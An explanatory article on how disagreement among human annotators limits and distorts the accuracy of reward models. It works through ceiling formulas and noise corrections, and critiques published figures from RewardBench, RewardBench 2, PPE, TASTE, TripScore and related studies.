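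Suppose four annotators split three to one over which of two responses is better. If the dissenter made a careless mistake, collecting more votes will help. When each person independently makes a mistake 25% of the time, the majority vote of 25 people is right about 99.7% of the time. But if most people make the same mistake, such as trusting a confident but false answer, more votes won't help and someone has to check the facts.

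If the prompt is ambiguous, annotators need more context. For example, the person asking for a PostgreSQL server could say whether they want a description or a simulated command line. If annotators understand "helpful" differently, the instructions should define the word.

If the dissenter simply has a different taste, more votes won't make the difference go away, and the dataset should record the preference split.

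Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding answers that reflect no settled preference (non-attitudes) or giving them less weight. This is the riskiest option because it discards or discounts a real opinion if the annotator did have one. In PluriHarms, removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average.

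Ghafouri and colleagues see this difference as a sign that inconsistency biases the results. But for this analysis they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across prompts on the same theme. Someone who distinguished harmless questions about privacy from harmful ones could therefore look inconsistent. Removing such people might leave a stricter group of annotators without making the ratings more valid. The researchers say it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering improves reward models.

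An unstable answer can also come from someone who cares about the outcome but is torn. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), Flanigan and Si use a runaway trolley to distinguish this conflict from indifference. Someone choosing whether to save an old sandwich or a plastic bag probably doesn't care, while someone choosing between their mother and 1,000 other people may care too much about both to decide. A forced choice records a preference in either case. In simulations, letting people report indecision could considerably reduce how many questions were needed to learn what they wanted. Offering a "can't decide" option, preferably separate from "no preference", would preserve information that is lost in a forced choice.

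### Should datasets preserve disagreement or test it first?

In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that datasets should preserve differences in annotators' judgements for their own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for "end in itself"). In their view, these differences reflect the diversity of human values, so they are worth keeping whether or not they make a model more accurate.

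Plank had earlier introduced the term "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022). She preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be valid. Xu and colleagues exclude misread instructions and accidental clicks from this variation and recommend better training and clearer guidelines to reduce such errors. They compare their approach to a court that issues one binding ruling but also publishes the dissenting opinions. A preference dataset could similarly publish every annotator's choice alongside the majority label.

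To support their view, Xu and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues as showing that pure annotation error explains less than 25% of disagreements. The taxonomy does not establish this, because even when two responses differ in a way that gives annotators a plausible reason to disagree, such as length, an annotator may still have chosen carelessly.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether annotators' answers reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine or preserve them. Otherwise, a dataset might record random answers as differences in values, and a personalised reward model might learn tastes that a person doesn't have.

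Ghafouri and colleagues argue that existing statistical models of noisy choices don't separate a weak preference from no preference, or from a reaction to irrelevant features such as the order of the responses. They accept that someone who chooses a response in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. They also argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persist among annotators who pass attention checks. In response to the objection that repeating questions is too expensive, they suggest repeating only a small share of the items.

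The two proposals can work together. Publishing individual judgements shows how people disagreed, and repeating some of the pairs shows how much of that disagreement is stable. The translation study supports doing both, because students differed from each other in lasting ways but also often changed their own answers.

Whether an annotator's consistent disagreement counts as an error also depends on the annotator's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between treating annotators as an extension of a system's designers, as a source of evidence, and as people with the authority to decide. InstructGPT's developers took the first approach, since they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Under that approach, an annotator who always preferred longer answers than the developers wanted would be wrong, even if the preference was sincere.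 If annotators are meant to represent the public, the same preference is part of what the dataset should measure.

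## What is the highest accuracy a model can reach against contested labels?

If 75% of people prefer the short necklace answer and the label is one random person's vote, the accuracy ceiling for the pair is 75%. This is the highest expected accuracy any model can reach from the prompt and responses alone.

For any pair, let m be the larger side of the preference split. It is 0.75 for the necklace pair, 0.5 when opinion is evenly divided and 1 when everyone agrees. A model does best by always choosing the more popular response, which matches a random person's vote with probability m. The ceiling for a whole benchmark is the average of m over its pairs:

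C = E[m]

C does not depend on why annotators disagree. The ceiling is the same whether a quarter of annotators firmly prefer the long answer or every annotator picks it by accident a quarter of the time. In the first case, a model could exceed the ceiling only if its input also identified the annotator.

### Working out the ceiling from an agreement rate

Benchmark developers rarely know m, but they often publish an agreement rate. Two randomly chosen people agree if both choose the more popular response, which has probability m², or both choose the other one, which has probability (1 − m)². The agreement rate is therefore

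a = E[m² + (1 − m)²]

On the necklace pair it is 0.5625 + 0.0625, or 62.5%, well below the ceiling of 75%.

To connect the two quantities, let d = 2m − 1. This is the popular response's lead, which is 0.5 when people split 75 to 25. Substituting it into both formulas gives

C = (1 + E[d])/2 and a = (1 + E[d²])/2

Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so a is never larger than C. The average of d also can't exceed the square root of the average of d², because a variance can't be negative. Together these facts give a range for the ceiling:

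a ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

| Agreement between two people | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63% | 75% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 81% | 81% | 89% |

The accuracy ceiling is lowest, and equals the agreement rate, when every pair is either unanimous or evenly divided. At 73% agreement, 46% of pairs would be unanimous and 54% evenly divided. The ceiling is highest when every pair has the same split. At 73% agreement, that split is about 84 to 16, which gives a ceiling of about 84%. Two benchmarks with the same agreement rate can therefore have ceilings 11 points apart.

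The formula assumes that both annotators and the person who supplied the label come from the same population. The 63% agreement in Anthropic's early dialogue data doesn't fit this assumption because it is between crowdworkers and researchers. The highest accuracy a model can reach against a crowdworker's label must still be at least 63%, but it could be as high as 100% if the crowdworkers always agreed with each other and the researchers preferred the other response on 37% of the pairs.

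### Why a model can beat the agreement rate

When each label is one person's vote, the agreement rate is a human reference because it measures how well one annotator predicts another, but a model can exceed it without special insight. On the necklace pair, two people's votes match 62.5% of the time, while a model that always picks the short answer matches a person's vote 75% of the time. The model scores 12.5 points higher because it never picks the minority answer, as annotators sometimes do.

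Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the common belief that a model can't agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. In their simulations, model performance could exceed agreement between annotators, especially when the annotators were noisy and applied different standards.

The belief persists in newer work, including *UrbanAlign* (2026), a paper on predicting how people judge images of cities. It uses a dataset in which people chose the safer-looking of two places. The evaluation randomly split the voters on each pair into two groups, whose majority choices matched 81.6% of the time. The paper calls this figure the human ceiling and, because its model scored 81.8%, suggests that the safety category is "fully solved within the noise margin". But by the same formula, the highest possible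 accuracy against one group's majority choice is between 81.6% and about 90%, so the model could have up to about eight points left to gain.

A score above the top of the range needs an explanation. The model may have seen the labels during training, or the labels and the agreement rate may come from different groups of annotators or different procedures. The score may also be high by chance, since a score near 75% on a test of 400 pairs typically varies by about two points.

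### What majority labels do to the ceiling

Because a majority label varies less than a single vote, the ceiling rises with the size of the panel:

| Preference split | One vote | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 69% |
| 70 to 30 | 70.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 98% |
| 90 to 10 | 90.0% | 97.2% | 99.1% | almost 100% |

In the middle row, any two people agree 58% of the time in every column. A model that always chooses the more popular response would score 70% against single votes and 83.7% against majorities of five, with the same behaviour in both cases. Accuracy against single votes measures how well a model predicts one person's preference. As more votes go into each majority label, accuracy becomes a closer measure of how well the model predicts what most people prefer.

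Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, argue that when there is no correct answer, the first question is usually the right one. If the aim is to please people, a system's value on an item is the share of people who agree with its choice. Scoring the system against one randomly chosen person estimates that share without bias, while scoring it against majority labels overestimates it. If 60% of people agree with each choice a system makes, its score against majority labels approaches 100% as the panels grow. They recommend scoring a system against each annotator separately and averaging the results, which uses all the votes without inflating the score.

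Majority labels can even change which of two models looks better. For example, a benchmark might have 100 pairs, with people split 95 to 5 on half of them and 55 to 45 on the other half. Model X chooses the less popular response on 15 of the closely divided pairs, and model Y does so on 10 of the lopsided ones. If the labels record what most of the population prefers, Y scores 90% and X scores 85%. Against individual votes, X scores 73.5% and Y scores 66%, because each of Y's mistakes goes against 95% of people, while each of X's goes against only 55%. If each label is the majority vote of three annotators, X still leads by about 76% to 69%. Y leads only when the panels are large enough to make the labels on closely divided pairs reliable.

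Majority labels suit a developer who has to pick one response for everyone and cares only how often it is the popular one, not how many users each choice disappoints.

### Correcting a score when there is a true answer

So far, this section has treated each vote as a statement of the annotator's own preference. But on some pairs one response really is better, as when one program works and the other crashes, and a vote for the other is a mistake. A model that always chose the better response would lose points whenever an annotator made such a mistake, so its measured accuracy would be too low.

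*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that researchers can observe how often annotators agree with each other, but not how often they are right. The simplest way to estimate accuracy from agreement is to assume that every annotator is right with the same probability r on every pair, and that their mistakes are independent. The agreement rate is then a = r² + (1 − r)², so agreement of 73% implies that r is about 0.839. This is also the highest value the ceiling on a model's accuracy could take at that agreement rate, because the calculation assumes the same split on every pair.

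Let t be the model's accuracy against the truth. With two options, the model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy A is

A = t × r + (1 − t)(1 − r)

and solving for t gives

t = (A + r − 1)/(2r − 1)

If measured accuracy is 0.75 and r is 0.839, t is 0.589/0.678, or about 0.87. A model that matches 75% of the votes would then choose the truly better response about 87% of the time.

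This correction depends heavily on the model's mistakes being unrelated to the annotators' mistakes. Resnick and colleagues show why with labels that are right 90% of the time. A perfect classifier would score 90% against them, but so would a classifier with a true accuracy of only 80% if it repeated all the annotators' mistakes and made an equal number of its own. In the worked example, 16.1% of the labels are wrong and the model disagrees with 25% of all labels. Its true accuracy is about 91% if those disagreements include every wrong label, and about 59% if they include none.

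Reward models learn from annotators' votes, so they probably share some of the annotators' errors, such as trusting a confident but false answer. If so, the corrected figure of 87% is too high.

The correction also assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. If annotators were always right on 46% of pairs and guessed on the rest, they would still agree 73% of the time but would be right only 73% of the time, instead of 83.9%. Putting r = 0.73 into the formula gives the model an impossible true accuracy of 104%.

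#### When there is nothing to correct towards

On the necklace question, t has no meaning. A score of 75% means that the model's choices matched three quarters of the votes. Raising the score to 87% would be a mistake, because the question has no correct answer against which to measure accuracy.

When anonymous votes on a pair of responses split evenly, everyone might be choosing at random, the population might contain two equal groups with firm views, or nobody might prefer either response and the form made them pick one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no test based only on such votes can reliably tell these cases apart, however many votes there are.

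They also prove that two additions to the data would be enough. Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference. Asking the same people twice measures lasting disagreement, using the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person changes their vote.

Someone has to judge from the task itself whether it has a correct answer. Even repeated votes don't establish this, because people can be consistently wrong about a fact.

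#### The correction in TripScore

In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used a correction of this kind for a system that scores travel plans. They recruited 203 travel experts and had three of them judge each of 1,468 pairs of plans. The experts could choose either plan or say that neither was satisfactory. Two experts gave the same answer 71.69% of the time.

With three options, two experts who are both wrong may still disagree, so the agreement formula becomes a = r² + (1 − r)²/2. Solving it gives an expert accuracy of r ≈ 83.9%. The scoring system matched the experts' labels 60.29% of the time, and Qu and colleagues converted this to a true accuracy of about 68.9%. They divided 68.9% by 83.9% and reported that the system had reached about 82.1% of the human ceiling.

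The formula in this calculation is for labels from one expert choosing among three options, but the 60.29% was measured against majority labels, on pairs where one of the two plans won a clear majority. Under the paper's own assumptions, when one plan is truly better, the majority label identifies it about 98% of the time. Correcting for label noise should therefore raise 60.29% only to about 61%.

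When everything is measured against the truth, the 83.9% is also a human reference, because it estimates how often one expert is right. A perfect system would score 100%, so dividing a system's accuracy by 83.9% compares it with a typical expert, not with the best possible system.

Qu and colleagues checked their assumptions by predicting how often all three experts would agree. They predicted about 59%, which matched the observed rate. But the check is weak, because if pairwise agreement among three people is 71.69%, all three must agree at least 57.5% of the time. The match also doesn't show that the experts were making errors about a true answer. The numbers would be the same if, on every pair, 84% of experts sincerely preferred one answer and the rest split equally between the other two.

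That second explanation is plausible here. The experts saw only plans that had already passed automatic checks for things like opening hours and the order of activities, so they could focus on subjective quality. There may be no correct answer to whether a traveller should see one more museum or have a free afternoon.

### Why small panels make the ceiling look too high

The range based on agreement is wide, so it is tempting to estimate m directly, by taking the share of votes that went to the winning response on each pair. With few votes per pair, this gives too high a ceiling. Four people voting on an evenly split pair will divide 2 to 2 only 37.5% of the time. They divide 3 to 1 half the time, and all choose the same response 12.5% of the time. The average share for the winner is

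0.375 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.6875

A benchmark made entirely of evenly split pairs would therefore appear to have a ceiling of about 69%, although no model could expect to score above 50%. This apparent ceiling is 75% with three votes per pair, 69% with five and 58% with 25. The bias is smaller on lopsided pairs. When the population splits 75 to 25, four votes give an average majority share of about 78%.

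Agreement doesn't have this problem, because any two votes on a pair are a fair sample of how often two people agree. On evenly split pairs, agreement averages 50% whether there are four votes or 400, so the formula correctly gives a ceiling of 50%.

#### Two reference figures in TASTE

The bias matters in practice in *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a study of professional designers' preferences among AI-generated designs such as posters and logos. Two groups of five designers ranked the output of four image generators on nine criteria, including typography and colour harmony. This produced 4,320 pairs of images with five judgements each.

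Zhu and colleagues give 74.1% as a human reference. They describe it as a single designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but they calculate it as the larger number of votes divided by five, which counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority. This makes a large difference when the panel splits 3 to 2. For each of the three designers in the majority, the other four are tied 2 to 2. For each of the two in the minority, the other four favor the other image 3 to 1. If a tie earns half a point, a designer's average accuracy is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0)/5, or 30%, while the published formula gives 60%.

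| Votes | Share of pairs | Published formula | One designer against the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 to 2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| All pairs | 100% | 74.1% | 60.2% |

The human reference that Zhu and colleagues describe is about 60%. The 74.1% figure is the ceiling for an odd task, guessing how one of these five designers voted when you already know how the five votes split. It is too high for predicting designers' votes in general. The vote counts imply that two designers agree 57.6% of the time, so the ceiling for predicting one designer's vote is between 57.6% and 69.5%.

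Five people tossing coins would produce an average majority share of 68.75%, so 74.1% is only about five points above chance. The paper gives the chance figure as 62.5%, but the probabilities in its appendix yield 68.75%.

The other reference figure, 76.7%, is a rough ceiling for accuracy against the majority vote of all five designers. It assumes that an ideal model would always be right when the vote was 5 to 0 or 4 to 1 and would guess when it was 3 to 2. Both assumptions are approximations. If designers in general are evenly split on a pair, chance alone still produces a 5 to 0 or 4 to 1 vote 37.5% of the time, and no model could predict which image wins. A 3 to 2 vote, however, often comes from a pair where designers in general do prefer one image, and a model could learn to recognise which.

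The agreement rate alone shows only that the highest accuracy a model can reach against the majority vote of five annotators is between 57.6% and 83%. It would be 83% if annotators split about 70 to 30 on every pair. Zhu and colleagues warn that any accuracy above 78% very likely comes from leaked data or faulty labels, but a good enough model could legitimately score above 78%.

The paper's own model scored 61.1%, which the paper describes as about 13 points below a single designer. Against the corrected human reference of 60.2%, the model is roughly level. The comparison isn't exact, because the model had to predict the majority of five designers and each designer the majority of four. A fair test would score the model against the same four votes as each designer.

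### How many people is a model worth?

Comparing a model with a single annotator sets a low bar. It can also be compared with a panel, whose majority vote is used to predict the vote of someone outside the panel. When people split 70 to 30 on every pair, one person predicts another's vote 58% of the time. The majority of a panel of three is right 61.4% of the time, a panel of five 63.5% and a panel of 25 about 69%. As the panel grows, its accuracy rises from the agreement rate of 58% toward the ceiling of 70%. A model that scores 62% predicts another person's vote better than a panel of three but worse than a panel of five.

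Resnick and colleagues call this measure rater equivalence. It is the size of the smallest panel that predicts another person's label at least as well as the model does, with both scored against the same held-out labels. The size can be fractional. For example, 1.96 means a panel with two people on 96% of items and one person on the rest.

Their preferred method uses the panel's votes to forecast the next annotator's vote instead of taking a simple majority. If 90% of other items with two positive votes and one negative vote received a positive vote next, the method forecasts a 90% chance of a positive vote for a new item with those votes. They score the forecasts with cross-entropy, the −log P penalty developers use to train reward models, so confident wrong forecasts receive the largest penalty.

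Resnick and colleagues applied this method to data from three earlier studies. The study closest to reward modelling asked people which of two Reddit images they preferred. Choosing the image with more net upvotes was worth 2.39 people, even though most images had received hundreds or thousands of votes. A system for detecting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 4.24 people, and 7.63 after the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match observed frequencies. A system for judging the credibility of news events was worth only 0.48 people.

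These numbers depend heavily on how the panel's votes are converted into a forecast. When Resnick and colleagues used raw vote shares as forecasts, Reddit's upvotes appeared equivalent to 11.41 people instead of 2.39. With raw shares, a panel of one forecasts either 0% or 100%, which cross-entropy penalizes severely when it is wrong, so the model looks better by comparison.

### Ceilings for essays and emotions

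Researchers on other labelling tasks have developed ways to narrow the estimate of the ceiling when each item has only a few labels. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) studies systems that predict the average of two people's marks for an essay. He defines an essay's true score as the average mark it would receive from the whole population of markers, so his method doesn't require an objectively correct mark.

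The correlation between two markers estimates the reliability of one mark, which is the share of its variation that comes from true differences between essays. If that reliability is 0.5, the average of two marks has a reliability of 0.667, because some of the markers' errors cancel out. A perfect predictor of the true score would then correlate with that average at √0.667, or 0.816. A system as error-prone as one human marker would reach √(0.5 × 0.667), or 0.577. Uto shows that these values also closely approximate quadratic weighted kappa, the usual measure in essay scoring, if the system's scores have the same average and spread as the markers'.

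| Essay dataset | Agreement between two markers | System as accurate as one marker | Perfect system | Best published system in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.817 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.685 |

The values are averages of weighted kappa over eight essay prompts in ASAP and six aspects of writing in ELLIPSE. On both datasets, the best system scores higher than the agreement between two markers and even the level expected of a system as accurate as one marker, but it remains more than 0.1 below the ceiling. Treating agreement between markers as the ceiling would have suggested that there was nothing left to improve. These comparisons are approximate because the published systems used slightly different scores or data splits. Uto's estimate of the ceiling also assumes that markers' errors are independent, so the real ceiling could be lower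 if markers share a bias.

Emotion labels are harder to work with because people choose among many options. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examines GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts with an average of 3.41 annotators each. The paper gives separate ceilings for predicting one annotator's label, the majority label and the whole distribution of labels, because these are different tasks.

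With the emotions grouped into seven categories, the uncorrected vote shares imply that even an ideal model would get 25.8% of single labels wrong. Correcting for the small number of votes raises this estimate to 39.1%. The classifier that Inoshita tested had an error rate of 38.8%, so it could improve by 13 percentage points under the first estimate but not at all under the second.

Inoshita estimated the share of the classifier's error that no model could remove, and his estimates ranged from 38% to 103% depending on the method. A share above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible model, so he treats it as a sign of a problem with the estimate or the data. After also varying the settings of his most conservative method, he concludes only that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable.

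To avoid one source of false optimism, he divides the annotators of each text into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one group's labels, and tests the classifier on the other's. If he used the same few votes for both, a majority that arose by chance would count as a real preference in the ceiling estimate and as a correct answer in the test.

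## What do scores on existing benchmarks measure?

Before RewardBench (2024), developers commonly tested reward models on pairs held out from older preference datasets, such as Anthropic's dialogues and OpenAI's summaries. Lambert and colleagues wrote that these test sets have known accuracy ceilings of 60 to 70% because annotators disagree. Yet the best scores on the two sets in the same paper are above 75%. Either the real ceilings are higher or something other than skill raised the scores.

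### Where the 60 to 70% figure comes from

Lambert and colleagues cite *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), a paper about incorrect and ambiguous pairs in preference data. It reports agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, and 72.6% between OpenAI's annotators. The range of 60 to 70% therefore looks like a rough summary of agreement rates, and a model can exceed those rates by always picking the more popular response.

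The table shows four reward models from the RewardBench paper. The first two have the highest scores on Anthropic's "helpful" test set and on OpenAI's summaries, and the last has the highest overall score on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Anthropic Helpful | OpenAI summaries | RewardBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b | 75.7% | 58.1% | 48.8% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa v2 | 70.9% | 76.7% | 54.3% |
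| RM-Mistral-7B | 72.0% | 60.5% | 79.3% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 69.7% | 65.0% | 89.0% |

Luck can't explain scores this far above 70%. The Helpful test has 6,192 pairs and the summary test has 9,000, so chance typically moves a score by only about half a point. Lambert and colleagues point out that some models with strong scores had trained on other parts of the same datasets. Such training helps a model learn what those annotators liked, but it can't raise expected accuracy above the true ceiling unless test pairs leaked into the training data.

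If none did, the scores show that the ceiling is at least about 75% on the Helpful set and 76% on the summaries. The summary figure is consistent with the 72% agreement among OpenAI's annotators on summary comparisons in the training data, which allows a ceiling anywhere from 72% to 83%. The published agreement rate for the Helpful set measures agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, so it doesn't give an upper limit.

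The last column shows that a high score on votes can reflect a narrow ability. The model with the best Helpful score did slightly worse on RewardBench than random guessing would. Its name suggests that its developers trained it on Anthropic's data, so it may have learned those crowdworkers' tastes and little else. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, it preferred the correct solution only 10.7% of the time. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model was probably reacting to style. The correct solutions are reference answers, and the incorrect ones come from a version of GPT-4. Lambert and colleagues warn that the format of such pairs could bias a model's choice.

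### Choosing pairs with a clear answer

Lambert and colleagues tried to avoid disputed labels by choosing pairs in which one response is better for a reason that someone can check. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four sections:

- **Chat** (358 pairs) mostly compares responses from models of very different ability, such as GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Alpaca 7B.
- **Chat Hard** (456 pairs) includes well-written responses that answer a slightly different question from the one in the prompt.
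- **Safety** (740 pairs) tests whether a reward model prefers refusals to harmful requests, and helpful answers to harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.
- **Reasoning** (1,431 pairs) compares correct code with buggy code and correct mathematical solutions with incorrect ones.

People then checked the pairs by hand. Their instructions were to prefer a smaller dataset over a contradictory one, but not to skip a pair just because the choice was hard, since that would make the benchmark artificially easy. They discarded about 10% of the candidates from MT-Bench, some because of factual errors.

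People can still disagree with a label that has been verified this way. In the hardest MT-Bench pairs, GPT-4 had scored one response slightly higher than the other, and the responses often differed mainly in style, such as length. The checkers accepted the label as long as there was a reason for it. The two answers to the necklace question could pass that test whichever one had the higher score. RewardBench has no repeated votes, so we don't know how many other people would have chosen the same response. Its accuracy ceiling is probably close to 100% on code, but a ceiling that high is an assumption on matters of style.

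Another way to raise the accuracy ceiling is to keep human votes but use only pairs where they strongly favor one response. RewardBench also reports results on older test sets, and for the one from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, Lambert and colleagues kept only pairs with a wide gap between the two responses' ratings, to make the better response easier to identify. RM-Mistral-7B scored 80.9% on this set and 72.0% on Anthropic Helpful. The filtering may account for some of that difference, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

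#### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues avoided labels based on people's or language models' preferences in their 2025 benchmark because such labels are subjective. About 70% of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts are real requests to chatbots that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In five of the six domains, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four.

| Domain | Prompts | How the builders identified wrong responses | Top model's score |
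|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models both judged the response inaccurate | 84.6% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program found that it broke a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Its answer differed from the majority answer, and a person checked the item | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o and human checkers applied written rules on when to help or refuse | 96.7% |
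| Focus | 495 | A language model had answered a slightly altered prompt | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | It was not one of several correct answers | 81.2% |

The top model is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, whose average over the six domains was 84.1%.

Malik and colleagues made the safety items conservative in areas where users may disagree about what a model should do. This makes the labels easier to defend, but we can infer little from the 96.7% score about requests on which people disagree. Those requests matter because safety was a cause of disagreement in 16% of the MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues studied.

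#### Scoring several correct answers

The Ties domain covers questions with more than one correct answer, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. Malik and colleagues want a reward model to score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. The domain's score is a weighted combination of two tests.

Suppose a reward model's scores for the seven correct colours range from 3.5 for indigo to 4.2 for blue, and its highest-scoring wrong answer is pink, at 2.4. The model passes the first test because indigo scores higher than pink. It passes the second because the gap between the lowest correct score and the highest wrong score (1.1 points) is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct scores (0.7 points).

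If indigo scored 2.6 instead, the model would still pass the first test but fail the second, because indigo would be only 0.2 points above pink and 1.6 points below blue. A policy trained on those scores would have a stronger incentive to replace indigo with blue than pink with indigo. If indigo scored 2.2, the model would fail both tests.

Ties is the only part of RewardBench 2 that penalises a strong preference where none is justified, but it doesn't test whether a model can predict how people's preferences split. Blue's original 0.7-point lead over indigo implies that about 67% of people would prefer blue. Multiplying every score by ten would raise that figure to 99.9% without changing either test result. No one voted on these answers, so the benchmark can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

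A high overall score doesn't guarantee a high score on Ties. Skywork scored 81.2% on Ties, well below the 90.6% for LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, which came third overall.

### What high scores on verified pairs show

In the 2024 RewardBench paper, ArmoRM has the highest overall score, 89.0%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is second with 88.1%, but the two averages cover different test sets. ArmoRM's average includes older preference test sets at half weight. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no results on those sets, so its average covers only the four main sections. On those four sections, ArmoRM's average is 90.8%, which makes its lead 2.7 points rather than 0.9.

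Chat was already close to saturated. The best model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, scored 99.4%, missing two of 358 pairs. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) later built reward models from 40 language models, and all scored roughly 90 to 95% on Chat. With only 358 pairs, a score in this range has a typical random error of more than one point, so the section can't reliably separate most of these models. Ahrabian and colleagues also note that such small differences make Chat scores hard to link to models' other abilities.

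Near-perfect accuracy on these pairs shows that a reward model can tell a good response from an obviously worse one, but not that it can choose between two good responses, let alone predict when people would disagree. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B produced a reward model that scored 93.9% on Chat but only 53.7% on Chat Hard, barely better than chance.

Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Some of the drop occurs because each item has four responses instead of two, which makes it harder to get right. The rest may come from harder comparisons, less familiar prompts or faulty labels.

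The 84.1% average also hides differences between domains. Skywork scored close to the maximum on Focus and Safety but failed about a third of the items on precise instructions.

### What high scores on votes show

Unlike RewardBench, the human-preference half of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between responses from two anonymous models. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these comparisons, removed duplicates and any containing personal information or potentially harmful content, and randomly selected 16,038 of the rest. The votes came from 6,120 people, and the prompts were in more than 121 languages.

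Each comparison has one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt. Voters cast an average of 2.6 votes each, but on different pairs. The paper describes no repeated votes on the same pair, so there is no agreement rate for estimating the ceiling.

Agreement rates on other datasets are only a rough guide to PPE's ceiling. In MT-Bench, experts agreed on 81% of first-question comparisons when neither called a tie, which would put the ceiling there between 81% and 89%. PPE also leaves ties out of its accuracy figure, but its prompts are far more varied, so its ceiling could be quite different. Estimating it directly would require showing the same pairs to more people, who might not know what the original user wanted.

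Frick and colleagues also use the votes in a way that depends less on any single person. They use the reward model's choices to calculate how often each of 20 chatbots would beat each of the others, then compare the results with the real win rates. The 190 pairs of chatbots have an average of about 84 comparisons each, so much of the noise in individual votes cancels out. But this measures how well the reward model predicts which chatbots people prefer overall. A reward model could rank the chatbots well and still often choose the wrong response to a particular prompt.

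#### Near or above the ceiling

Suppose researchers collected repeated votes and estimated an accuracy ceiling of 80%. A reward model that scored 79% might be very good at predicting which response most people prefer, but it might have reached that score partly by sharing voters' biases. If most voters favour long, heavily formatted answers, a model that does the same will often agree with them, even when the shorter answer is more accurate.

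Votes alone don't show whether people preferred a response for its style or its substance, but the other half of PPE, which checks correctness automatically, can help separate the two. Its NaiveVerbosityModel baseline, which appears to pick the longer response, chose the correct one in 46% of pairs on average and in 31% on a programming test. A model that predicts votes well but scores poorly on these checks may be relying on style.

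But a bias towards length can't push a model's expected accuracy above the true ceiling, because the ceiling already reflects every preference that most voters share. If the model scored 88%, the first thing to check would be the 80% estimate, which may be too low, like the 60 to 70% figure for the older datasets. If the estimate is sound and the test is large, leaked votes become a likely explanation. Frick and colleagues point out that they can collect a new set of votes at any time, which would largely solve the problem of leaks.

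### Are the labels right?

Leaks and shared biases are also a concern on benchmarks with supposedly clear answers, because some of those answers are wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for bad labels by comparing the answers that 114 AI models gave to 20,986 test items from seven benchmarks, including RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods developed for human exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the version that Land and Bikel used, the probability that a model's answer matches the label is

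P = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the probability changes with ability. The weakest models match the label with probability close to c, and the strongest with probability close to d.

Stronger models match the label more often on a normal item, but they should match it less often if the label is wrong, because they are better at finding the right answer. Land and Bikel therefore fitted the formula to each item twice, with d set to 1 and then to 0, and flagged the item as a likely mislabel if setting d to 0 explained the models' answers better.

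They flagged 874 items, about 5% of those they could analyse. To check the flags, they had GPT-5.4 use several strong models' judgements of each item to classify its label as correct, wrong or subjective. It classified 81% of the flagged items as wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. About 18,300 items were not flagged, so that 3% amounts to roughly 550 more questionable labels. The method may therefore miss around two in five questionable labels.

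| Benchmark section | Share of analysed items flagged |
|---|---|
| RewardBench: Chat | 13% |
| RewardBench: Chat Hard | 10% |
| RewardBench: Safety | 4% |
| RewardBench: Reasoning | under 1% |
| RewardBench 2: Factuality | 10% |
| RewardBench 2: Precise instruction following | 21% |
| RewardBench 2: Mathematics | 9% |
| RewardBench 2: Safety | 7% |
| RewardBench 2: Focus | 10% |

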